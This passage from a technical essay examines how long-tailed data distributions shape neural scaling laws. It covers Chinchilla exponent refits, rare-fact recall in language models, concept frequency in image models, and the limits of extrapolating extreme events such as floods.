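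Feldman considers an example with 50,000 kinds of case, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a sample of 50,000 observations. About 17% of the observations are singletons, meaning the only ones of their kind in the sample, so by the Good–Turing estimate about 17% of new cases will be of kinds the learner has never seen. If there are ten equally common labels, guesses on those cases are wrong nine times in ten, so even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%. If a learner fails to fit the singletons, its error is about 7 percentage points higher. Memorising the singletons removes those 7 points, but only more data or some resemblance between kinds can reduce the 15%.

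Real photographs never repeat exactly, so Feldman has to assume that learning one member of a group tends to make the learner right about the others. He also assumes that the label cannot be predicted from the rest of the data. If it can be predicted, a good learner does not need to memorise it.

Feldman and Zhang later tested whether memorised examples are useful in practice, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Retraining a network without each training example in turn, to see which test answers change, would take far too much computation, so they developed estimates that they describe as essentially as accurate. Some of the memorised examples were outliers or had wrong labels, but others significantly improved accuracy on test images that looked similar to them. This is good evidence for Feldman's mechanism, in which memorising a single rare example helps with others like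 it. It also helps explain why limiting memorisation, for instance to protect privacy or make a model smaller, tends to reduce accuracy most on rare groups. The experiment did not measure how quickly error falls with more data, so it cannot show that the shape of the tail determines the learning curve.

### Whether the tail sets the exponent

Hutter calls his learner "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", mainly because it cannot generalise. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial data on which a lookup table would fail. Each example is generated by a grammar that starts with a class label. One rule replaces the label with a short string of symbols, and further rules replace those symbols, level by level. The network is given only the final string. There are so many possible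 strings that whole examples hardly ever repeat, so the network has to learn the rules. At one level, the rules' frequencies follow Zipf's law, which makes some rules rare.

When the task is classification (working out the label from the bottom row), the tail does set the exponent. The number of examples needed to learn a rule grows as 1/f, where f is the rule's frequency, and the error eventually falls as N^(−(β−1)/β), as it does for Hutter's learner. The number of examples needed before this power law appears depends on the grammar. With two levels, 100 symbols and 100 rules per symbol, it appears only well beyond 10,000 examples. Deep convolutional networks, a type often used for images, followed the predicted curves closely. The tail therefore still slowed their learning even though they generalised across examples, because they had to learn each rare rule separately.

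Next-token prediction, the main training task for language models, gave a different result. In this task, the model predicts each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Rare rules in the grammar still took more data to learn, and learning the common rules didn't help with them. But the exponent depended on the grammar's levels, because more data lets the model detect relations between symbols that are further apart and so reconstruct deeper levels. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had learning curves with the same long-run slope whether the rules were all equally common or a single rule had all the probability. The tail affected only the details of the curve and the height at which it flattened out.

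A simpler version of this experiment, with a one-level grammar, bears on whether the data needed grow as 1/p or 1/p². Even a perfect model can't fully predict the next symbol in this grammar, so the training labels are ambiguous. The loss of one-layer transformers still approached its floor with the exponent (β−1)/β, which corresponds to 1/p. The experiment does not refute Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's result, because only the common examples are ambiguous in their construction. But it suggests that ambiguous labels and gradient-based training are not enough to make the data needed grow as 1/p².

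Zou and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the two exponents. They treat learning as a frontier that moves from common patterns to rare ones, leaving nearly all the patterns behind it learned and nearly all those ahead unlearned. The frontier moves at the speed Hutter's formula gives when data are the bottleneck, but more slowly when the number of training steps is, because rare patterns come up less often and each appearance also corrects a smaller share of the remaining error. They conclude from an analysis of simplified networks that the steps needed to learn a pattern of frequency p grow at least as fast as 1/p². In an experiment with 1,000 kinds of token and β = 1.5, the measured exponent was about 2.03.

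This gives nearly the same slow exponent as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, but the exponent applies to training steps and does not depend on ambiguous labels. A developer short of data could therefore take more steps by reusing the same data. Hutter points out that some models, such as GPT-3, train on almost no item more than once, so they need more data to take more steps. Zou and colleagues call scaling laws "statistical inevitabilities", which is too strong because their theory assumes separate patterns with Zipf frequencies. Their experiments build in the same assumption, so they confirm the derivation but do not show that real language has this structure.

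For real text, there is evidence that the exponent depends instead on how fast the usable context grows with training data and how fast longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) observe that words further apart are less strongly related. A relation between words at a distance n is detectable only when it exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√N for a training set of N tokens. If the strength of the relation falls as n^(−c), the model can use about N^(1/(2c)) preceding tokens. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−g) with the length of usable context, then the loss above its floor falls as N^(−g/(2c)).

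The theory has no adjustable parameters, because c and g can both be measured without fitting anything to the learning curve. Its formula does not include word frequencies, although they may influence c and g indirectly. The predicted slopes matched those of transformers trained on short generated stories and on Wikipedia articles. This match is impressive, but two modest datasets are limited evidence about models that train on trillions of tokens.

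A power-law learning curve can also arise without a long tail. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen connected point. All the points were about equally common, and neither the network nor the walks contained a power law. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75, and a power law fitted far better than an exponential. Inferring a Zipf exponent from an observed power law therefore requires independent evidence about how the task breaks down into parts.

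Some of that evidence comes from board games, where researchers can change how often each position occurs. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. The frequencies of positions in Connect Four and a similar game followed Zipf's law with exponents of about 0.8 to 1.0. The program made larger errors on rarer positions, even though a conventional solver could solve them much faster than common ones, so frequency seems to have mattered more than difficulty. When Neumann and Gros changed how much randomness the program used to choose its moves, both the Zipf exponent and the exponent relating playing strength to model size changed. The relationship between the two exponents was curved, whereas the theory they were testing predicts a straight line. These results support a link between tails and scaling,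 but they concern model size and so do not test Hutter's formula for data.

In two other games, checkers and Oware, large enough models played worse than smaller ones. Late positions were unusually common in these games but had little effect on who won. The larger models became more accurate on late positions and less accurate on the early positions that mattered more. A learner that concentrates on frequent cases can therefore get worse at its task even as its average error falls.

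### What fitted curves show about language and driving

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their argument with the Chinchilla law, the best-known measurement of language-model scaling. They write that, under this law, error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples raised to a power below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting error from 1% to 0.01% would take 10^20 times as much data.

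The Chinchilla law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the formula

loss = E + A/(parameters)^a + B/(tokens)^b,

where E is a floor that no model can get below, and b is the exponent for data. Their published value of b was 0.28, nearly three times the figure in the essay.

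Later work suggests that even 0.28 was too low. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the published formula did not fit that data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded its results enough to distort predictions. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small, because such precision would have required over 600,000 training runs and there had probably been fewer than 500. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the reconstructed data points and gets an exponent of about 0.46 when it minimises errors in the loss, or 0.44 when it minimises errors in its logarithm. Barkeshli and colleagues found an exponent of around 0.5 in their own language experiments with small models.

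| Exponent for data | Source | Data for a tenfold cut in loss above the floor | Data for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 10 billion times more | 10^20 times more |
| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues | about 3,700 times more | about 14 million times more |
| 0.44 | *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, logarithm of the loss | about 180 times more | about 33,000 times more |
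| 0.46 | *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, loss itself | about 150 times more | about 23,000 times more |

The essay's figure implies that the hundredfold cut would take 10^20 times more data, while the refits imply around 30,000 times more. That is still a great deal of data, but the essay's estimate is more than a thousand trillion times too high. The fitted formula also assumes that the model's size is not the limiting factor, and nobody has tested it over anything close to a hundredfold cut.

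Dębowski reports that Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.095 for data in 2020. Their formula has no floor on the loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can make an exponent appear less than half its true size. Suppose the floor is 2, and ten times as much data lowers the loss from 3 to 2.5. The part above the floor has halved, which gives an exponent of 0.30, but a formula without the floor gives 0.08 from the same two measurements.

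Estimating the floor and the exponent together is difficult because a lower floor with a smaller exponent can fit a short stretch of curve almost as well as a higher floor with a larger exponent. The standard procedure, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes it, adjusts five parameters at once from 4,500 different starting combinations and keeps the best fit. A difference of 0.02 between refits therefore means little, but the gap between 0.1 and 0.45 is too large to dismiss for this reason.

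The refits are also evidence against explaining language-model scaling by data needs that grow as 1/p². Under that formula, an exponent of 0.44 to 0.46 would require a β of about 9 to 12, which is hardly a long tail. Under the 1/p formula, it would require a β of about 1.8. Dębowski instead derives the learning curve from the statistics of text and gets a data exponent of 0.2, equivalent to a β of 1.25. The gap between 0.2 and 0.45 is another reason to doubt that one simple tail explains how language models improve.

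For driving, the closest comparison is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), which studied transformers that predict how road users will move and plan the car's own path. It found that as the computing budget grows, the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the best dataset size. If this describes the exponents, ten times as much computation calls for a model about four times larger and about two and a half times as much data. In a loss formula like Chinchilla's, the exponent for data would then be 1.5 times the exponent for model size, compared with about 1.3 times in the Chinchilla refits. But this ratio is consistent with both slow and fast learning, so it doesn't show how heavy the tail of rare cases in driving is. The models also improved in closed-loop tests, in which the car's own decisions affect what happens next.

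### Why language-model loss is not a failure rate

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then apply their exponent to driving, and say that safe driving requires error rates far below one in ten thousand. In doing so, they treat a language model's loss as if it were a failure rate.

The loss on a token is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the reported loss is the average over all tokens. Suppose that after "The rider fell off his", the next word is "motorcycle" 60% of the time and "horse" 40% of the time. A perfect model assigns exactly those probabilities and still has an average loss of 0.67 here, because the text itself is unpredictable. The floor is the average of this unavoidable loss over all tokens, and is about 1.9 per token in the Chinchilla refits.

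Even after the floor is subtracted, the loss does not measure how often a model fails. Suppose a question has one right answer and the model always gives its most probable answer. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss on that question from 0.51 to 0.11 without changing the response. If there is only one other possible answer, raising the probability from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by only 0.2 but changes the response from wrong to right. In Hutter's model, the loss and the failure rate follow almost the same curve because his learner has learned each case either completely or not at all, whereas a language model can learn a case partly.

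Failing on one very rare fact barely changes the average, as with the fallen rider. Neumann and Gros note that a language model's loss tends to track its accuracy on practical tasks, so the loss is still a useful guide to general ability. But to find out how much data a rare fact needs, researchers have to measure accuracy on facts grouped by how often they appear in the training data.

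## Rare facts and rare concepts in language and image models

Many web pages mention that Dante was born in Florence, but very few give the birthplace of a minor poet, so a language model gets far more chances to learn the first fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of this difference by counting the training documents relevant to each factual question.

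### Counting the documents behind a fact

For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, a program that recognises different names for the same person or place, and ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text for about three weeks. They then put the questions to models whose training text is public, in closed-book tests where the model cannot look anything up.

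BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions whose subject and answer appeared together in around ten training documents. It answered more than 55% correctly when there were around 10,000 such documents per question. The same pattern appeared in a second family of models and on a second set of questions, and larger models did better.

The counts are approximate, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention both names was still a better way to predict accuracy than counting those that mention one. Among questions with fewer than five shared documents, neither the number of documents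 mentioning the subject nor the number mentioning the answer predicted accuracy.

To test whether relevant documents improve accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong. The second run was also 30% shorter, but they describe the effect of that as slight. This is good evidence that accuracy depends on these documents, but the experiment only compares having all of them with having none, so it does not show how much accuracy improves when the number of relevant documents rises from ten to a hundred.

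### Counting concepts in pictures

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about images. They tested 34 models: ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and 24 image generators. Developers often call such models "zero-shot", meaning that they can handle a category without any training aimed at it. Udandarao and colleagues suspected that the training data already contained the categories.

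They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including objects, scenes and activities. For each concept, they searched the training captions for the word and ran an image-tagging model on the pictures, then counted the pairs in which both the caption and the picture contained the concept. They needed to check both because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and picture had no concept in common.

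Accuracy had a log-linear relation to a concept's count in the training data, rising by a roughly fixed amount each time the count increased by a fixed factor. This relation appeared in CLIP models of different sizes and designs, in four of the five training datasets, and in tests of both classification and image search. For the image generators, which used the fifth dataset, image-quality scores followed a similar trend. More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies.

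Udandarao and colleagues then built "Let It Wag!", a test of 130,000 pictures covering the 290 concepts that were rarest across the training datasets, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Among the higher-capacity models, though, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for the more accurate ones.

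### What "exponential data for linear gains" means

BLOOM's results are convenient for illustrating a log-linear relation, since they rise by about 30 points while the number of documents grows a thousandfold. On a straight line between the two results, each tenfold increase in documents adds ten points:

accuracy in % = 15 + 10 × log₁₀(number of relevant documents).

Accuracy rises linearly as the number of documents grows exponentially. The table combines this relationship with N = k/p, where p is now the share of all documents that are relevant to the fact.

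| Accuracy | Relevant documents needed (k) | Total documents if p is 1 in 1 million | Total documents if p is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 35% | 100 | 100 million | 1 billion |
| 45% | 1,000 | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| 55% | 10,000 | 10 billion | 100 billion |

The rule N = k/p gives the data needed as facts become rarer, which grows in proportion to 1/p. The exponential growth in the log-linear relation is with accuracy, not rarity: it describes how much more data is needed to raise accuracy on a fact of any given rarity. For a fixed training set, the relation looks rather mild, because a fact ten times rarer loses only ten points of accuracy.

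At high accuracy, further gains would take less extra data under a log-linear relation than under the power laws for long tails. On BLOOM's line, going from 90% to 99% accuracy, a tenfold cut in error, would take about eight times as many documents. Hutter's memorising learner needs 100 times as much data for the same cut when the Zipf exponent is 2. But BLOOM's line would pass 100% at about 300 million documents, so the real curve has to flatten somewhere. These studies measured the middle of the curve, so they are a poor guide to the last few percentage points, which matter most where a rare failure is dangerous.

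### Whether frequency is really the cause

Both studies compared different facts or concepts within the same training data. They did not vary how often a single fact appeared, except by deleting all its documents, so another factor correlated with frequency could explain part of the slope.

Question difficulty probably doesn't explain why models are less accurate on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on questions about the rarest facts. They suggest that these questions tend to be simpler and that the Wikipedia pages about rare things are shorter. This result doesn't show that rare facts are as easy to memorise as common ones.

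Difficulty is harder to rule out for images. A wormsnake looks much like other small snakes, and a tropical kingbird like other kingbirds, so some rare concepts in "Let It Wag!" would be hard to identify even with plenty of pictures. But a model chooses from only 290 categories in that test, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet, which should make it easier.

Udandarao and colleagues also checked whether models might do well on common concepts because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests from a dataset of 200 million image-text pairs. Accuracy dropped a good deal, but the log-linear relation remained. They also found the same relation in models trained only on 30 million computer-generated pairs with a different mix of concepts. This second result is not fully independent evidence, because the image generators they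 tested often drew rare concepts wrongly. If the generator behind those 30 million pairs had the same weakness, its rare concepts would have had worse labels as well as fewer examples.

Neither check separates the effect of a concept's own frequency from the effect of how often similar concepts appear. Pictures of other dog breeds probably help a model learn a common breed, while fewer objects closely resemble an ocarina (a small wind instrument). The tagging model could also miss rare concepts more often than common ones, which would make them look rarer than they are.

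Miscounting can change the slope too. If the same share of counted documents contained the fact at every frequency, the curve would only shift sideways. But famous people and places appear together for many reasons, so the share may fall as the count rises. Suppose that half of the ten documents about a minor poet give the birthplace, but only one in twenty of the 10,000 documents about a famous one do. The number of useful documents then rises from 5 to 500, so a gain of 30 points is 15 points per factor of ten, rather than the 10 estimated from the original counts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that such overcounting may be why studies of natural text find slower learning than studies with invented facts.

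### How many exposures a fact needs

Invented facts avoid most of these problems, because researchers can decide how often each one appears. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) made up biographies that each gave six facts about a person, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They divided the people into nine groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. Names and facts were random, so the frequent facts were no easier, better labelled or more closely related to common knowledge than the rare ones. In one experiment, they mixed the biographies of 20,000 people into ordinary web text and trained a small model on it.

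The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from around 20% at about 10 exposures to around 80% at about 100, where one exposure is one biography containing the fact. That is about 60 points for a tenfold increase in exposures, compared with about 10 points for BLOOM. The models and tests are too different for an exact comparison, and Lu and Zhang tested recall with a phrasing that the model had seen in training. Still, such a large difference suggests that much of BLOOM's gentle slope came from differences between facts and from miscounting rather than from slow learning of each fact.

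Average accuracy can rise gradually even when a model learns each fact abruptly, if it learns some facts after ten documents and others only after 10,000. So "exponential data for linear gains" may be a fair description of a whole collection of facts but a misleading one of any single fact in it.

Other experiments give larger values of k. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* tested models with 360 million parameters on invented facts in multiple-choice form. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper also cites Allen-Zhu and Li, who found near-perfect memorisation after 1,000 exposures. Together, these results put k between ten and a thousand for small models, depending on the learner, the text and how reliable the recall has to be. Even one model may have no single value of k. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that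 there may be no definite moment at which a model has learned a fact, so it measures recall as a function of how often the model has seen the fact.

The number format used in training also affects k. Lu and Zhang repeated their experiments with most of the model's multiplications rounded to four bits instead of the usual sixteen, which can make training cheaper. On web text, the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, but its average loss was only about 2% higher, so a developer who tracked only that loss would hardly notice the change.

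According to *Facts in Stats* (2025), a model must see a fact in varied contexts to recall it successfully, and repeating the fact in one template is not enough. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a related problem when an already trained model is trained further on new facts. Repeating a statement could teach the model to recite it, but increasing the training from 24 to 192 steps did not improve accuracy on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. A hundred copies of one news report may therefore teach a model much less than a hundred independent accounts.

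### Whether the old extrapolations held

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more data would solve the problem. Five times as much text of the same kind would add only about seven points on the line fitted to BLOOM. Combining different collections of text would not help much either, because a fact that is rare in one tends to be rare in the others. The rank correlations between the document counts in their five collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

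"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" also estimates how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts as well as people do. Among BLOOM models of different sizes, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people or a strong question-answering system, over five million times as many as the largest model tested. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 as an example, a thousand times fewer, and its appendix notes that the estimate varies between models and question sets. The target was also demanding for a model answering from memory, because the people could read the relevant text and the question-answering system could retrieve documents.

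Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide a more recent estimate. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the references were real. One of them co-founded that service, but the other four compared its verdicts with human ratings, and the two agreed 94.4% of the time. Smith and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results from 16 of the models:

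quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The curve explains about 60% of the variation. Its coefficients imply that making the model ten times larger improves the score about as much as having well over a thousand times as many works on the topic. This probably understates the effect of repetition, because a new paper on a topic often adds another reference to remember and does not always repeat an old one. Still, the result suggests that a larger model can make up for some scarcity in the data. The papers recalled by Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, were mostly famous, with a median of 2,419 citations. The median for the 405-billion-parameter version was 806.

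The rarest topic, school dropout prevention in rural areas, had 32 works, while climate change had about 1.2 million. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 20,000 times smaller than Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of 10^18. The two studies used different tests, so the smaller figures don't directly correct the larger one, but the gap shows how much such estimates depend on the models and questions used.

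In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) challenge the older interpretation more directly. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the answer, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. It counted as recalled if the model could answer four questions without the passage. Two of these reversed the relation, for example by asking which band first played at a venue when the passage had named the band before the venue.

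GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. Thinking, in which the models generate intermediate reasoning before answering, cut the failures to 11% or 12%. Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Test | Model | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
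| Trivia questions, 10,000 or 10 relevant documents (Kandpal and colleagues) | BLOOM-176B | over 55% | 25% |
| Reference quality, climate change or rural school dropout (Smith and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia facts stored (Calderon and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking (same study) | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking (same study) | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.9% | 83.4% |

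The definitions exaggerate the difference between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and to recall only 66%, even though the tests were equally hard. The effect of thinking is better evidence that the distinction is real. Models with built-in thinking used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had apparently not stored.

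Wikipedia's facts are also probably easier for models to learn than most rare facts, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training data, and even its least-viewed pages are well documented compared with a village history or a local court rule. The results show that models can store facts about fairly obscure subjects with far less growth in size than the 2023 extrapolation seemed to imply, but not that current models have stored most of the world's rare facts.

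Larger models still do better on factual questions, and common facts are still easier than rare ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions. It fits accuracy as a straight line against the logarithm of model size, then uses the line to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. The earlier forecast failed because it turned the line for one model family, BLOOM, into a requirement for all later models, which differ from BLOOM in their training data and methods as well as in size.

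### Looking the fact up

A model does not need to memorise a fact if it can look it up when asked. For each question, Kandpal and colleagues gave models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose greatly, especially on rare facts. The models, which usually do better on common facts, now did better on rare ones, as people had.

In practice, a system has to find the passage first. When Kandpal and colleagues used a standard keyword search to supply three paragraphs, accuracy improved at every frequency, and most of all on questions about rare facts, even though the search was slightly worse at finding passages about them. *NanoKnow* (2026) found a similar pattern. Without documents, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with common answers as on those with rare ones, and supplying documents reduced the effect of frequency but did not remove it. Neither study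 tested a leading current model with live web search, which gives access to far more rare facts but also to far more misleading pages.

With retrieval, a model needs one relevant document instead of tens or hundreds. But someone must have written the fact down, and the search must find it among millions of other documents.

### Arbitrary facts and general rules

A poet's birthplace is an arbitrary fact because a model can't deduce it from other facts about the poet. Text about other poets might help a model guess the country, but not the town. A model can answer other questions about rare subjects with only a general rule and a few specific facts. For example, two people could have met while both were in office only if their terms overlapped. A model can learn this rule from text about presidents and apply it to town councillors whose terms it knows.

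For *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) rewrote 3,300 true-or-false questions and claims, most about well-known people and things, to be about obscure ones. For instance, a question about whether François Mitterrand and Barack Obama could have met as presidents became one about two little-known council members. The accuracy of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, fell from 88% on the original questions to 67% on the rewritten ones, although it still answered 97% of them.

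The fall from 88% to 67% is larger than it appears, because random guessing gets 50% on true-or-false questions. If true and false answers were equally common and the model guessed whenever it could not work out the answer, it would have worked out 76% of the answers when it scored 88%, but only 34% when it scored 67%.

The drop in accuracy seems to have come mostly from wrong facts. With two worked examples before each question, the share of o1's factual statements that Wikidata, a public database, supported fell from 98% to 58% on the questions about obscure people. Its score for valid reasoning steps also fell, from 0.95 to 0.79. Reasoning itself may get worse with unfamiliar subjects, but Toroghi and colleagues also added an extra step to some questions when they rewrote them, so part of the fall may be because the questions were harder. Giving o1 the correct facts about the obscure people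 and seeing whether its accuracy returned to 88% would help to settle this. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment with supplied passages is a simpler version of that test, and the disadvantage of rare subjects disappeared in it.

Invented languages allow a purer test of rules, because their rules are new. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models tasks in such languages and searched eight large training collections for 19 representative pieces of text from the tasks and answers. Only one appeared, between one and four times in a collection, in apparently unrelated contexts. The paper concludes that models could not plausibly have succeeded by recalling the answers. The search cannot rule out that the models had seen similar rules in other forms, but handling a rare case requires learning a rule in one form and using it in another.

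Many practical problems need both a rule and an arbitrary fact. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs. General medical reasoning helps a model little if it has not learned which signs go with which rare disease. The paper describes a similar gap in law, where models can do well on bar exams but invent answers about local statutes.

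A driving system can handle a fallen motorcycle rider mostly with general rules, because if it can recognise a person lying in the road, it can apply its usual rule against hitting people. But a hand signal that traffic police use in only one city has an arbitrary meaning, which the system can learn only from examples or a written explanation.

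## Predicting events that the data do not contain

Any estimate of the probability of a flood higher than all previous ones depends on what the forecaster assumes about water levels above the record, because nobody can record such a flood until it happens. By contrast, engineers can explain an unfamiliar hand signal to a driving system or record more examples of it.

### Why extrapolation needs an assumption

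Mossel and Ohannessian proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) that every method must make such an assumption. The missing mass is the total probability of all outcomes that do not appear in a sample. For any method of estimating it, there is some distribution on which the relative error exceeds a fixed size with at least a fixed probability, even at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

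The proof uses a distribution like that of the number of coin tosses needed to get heads. One toss has a probability of 1/2, two tosses 1/4, three tosses 1/8, and so on. Each outcome after the first comes in two versions, A and B, one of which is three times as common as the other. The more common version may be A for some outcomes and B for others, and the statistician does not know which.

Suppose a sample contains both versions of every outcome up to nine tosses, version A of ten tosses, and nothing else. The missing mass is the probability of version B of ten tosses plus the probability of all longer runs. The two versions of ten tosses have a total probability of 1/1,024, and so do all the longer runs combined. If B is the more common version, the missing mass is 1.75/1,024, or about 0.17%. If B is the rarer version, it is 1.25/1,024, or about 0.12%. Either distribution could have produced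 this sample, so a method that uses only the sample has to give the same estimate for both. The best compromise, about 0.14%, is a sixth too low if B is more common and a sixth too high if B is rarer.

A larger sample would show which version of ten tosses is more common, but the same problem would then arise for larger numbers of tosses. Mossel and Ohannessian build their distribution one outcome at a time, always choosing the version that makes the method fail.

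The proof guarantees only that such confusing samples occur with a probability of at least 2 in 10,000, so it does not show that estimates usually fail, although Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the highest figure they could prove. The problem also disappears under a strong enough assumption. If the statistician knows that the data come from ordinary tosses of a biased coin, the common outcomes reveal the bias, which gives the probability of every long run. The Good–Turing estimate also works for power-law tails, because a large sample from one always contains many outcomes seen exactly once. A heavy tail therefore slows learning but makes it easier to estimate how much remains unseen.

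Mossel and Ohannessian extend the result to continuous quantities such as river levels, where the unknown is the chance that the next observation will exceed the highest so far. For 100 independent years in a stable climate, this chance averages 1/101, or about 1%, because the next year is as likely as any of the previous 100 to have the highest flood. The true chance after a particular century depends on how extreme its highest flood was, and in 95% of centuries it lies between 0.025% and 3.6%. The theorem implies that no method of analysing the recorded levels can reliably estimate this chance for every possible distribution.

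### Estimating a thousand-year flood

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such problems, assumes that the tail of the distribution is regular. Under fairly mild conditions, the highest value in a long period, such as a year of daily river levels, then approximately follows one family of distributions. The probability that a year's highest level stays below x is

exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

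Here μ sets the typical level of the yearly maxima and σ sets how much they vary. The shape parameter ξ determines how the tail behaves. If ξ is negative, floods have a maximum possible level. If it is zero, the probability of higher floods falls off exponentially, and if it is positive, the probability falls off more slowly, as a power law.

The T-year return level is the level that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T:

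return level = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1].

When ξ is zero, this becomes μ − σ × ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)).

Suppose a forecaster fits the formula to 100 yearly maxima and gets a μ of 5 metres, a σ of 0.5 metres and a ξ of zero. The thousand-year level is then 5 + 0.5 × 6.91, about 8.45 metres. The usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of about 0.79 metres, so the 95% interval runs from about 6.9 to 10.0 metres. If the forecaster had assumed that ξ was zero instead of estimating it, the interval would have been only 7.9 to 9.0 metres. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the shape parameter ξ, which has a standard error of about 0.07. The forecaster cannot distinguish a ξ of zero from one of 0.1 or −0.1 with a century of data, but the difference greatly affects estimates of levels far beyond the data.

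| Shape parameter ξ | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | Chance of a flood above 10 metres in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.8 metres | 7.5 metres | zero |
| 0 | 7.3 metres | 8.5 metres | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 metres | 10.0 metres | 1 in 1,000 |

A thousand years of records would reduce the standard error of the thousand-year level to about 0.25 metres, but only if the climate had stayed the same. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that places on land now break heat records several times more often than they would in a stable climate. Older data may therefore come from a distribution that no longer applies.

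### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

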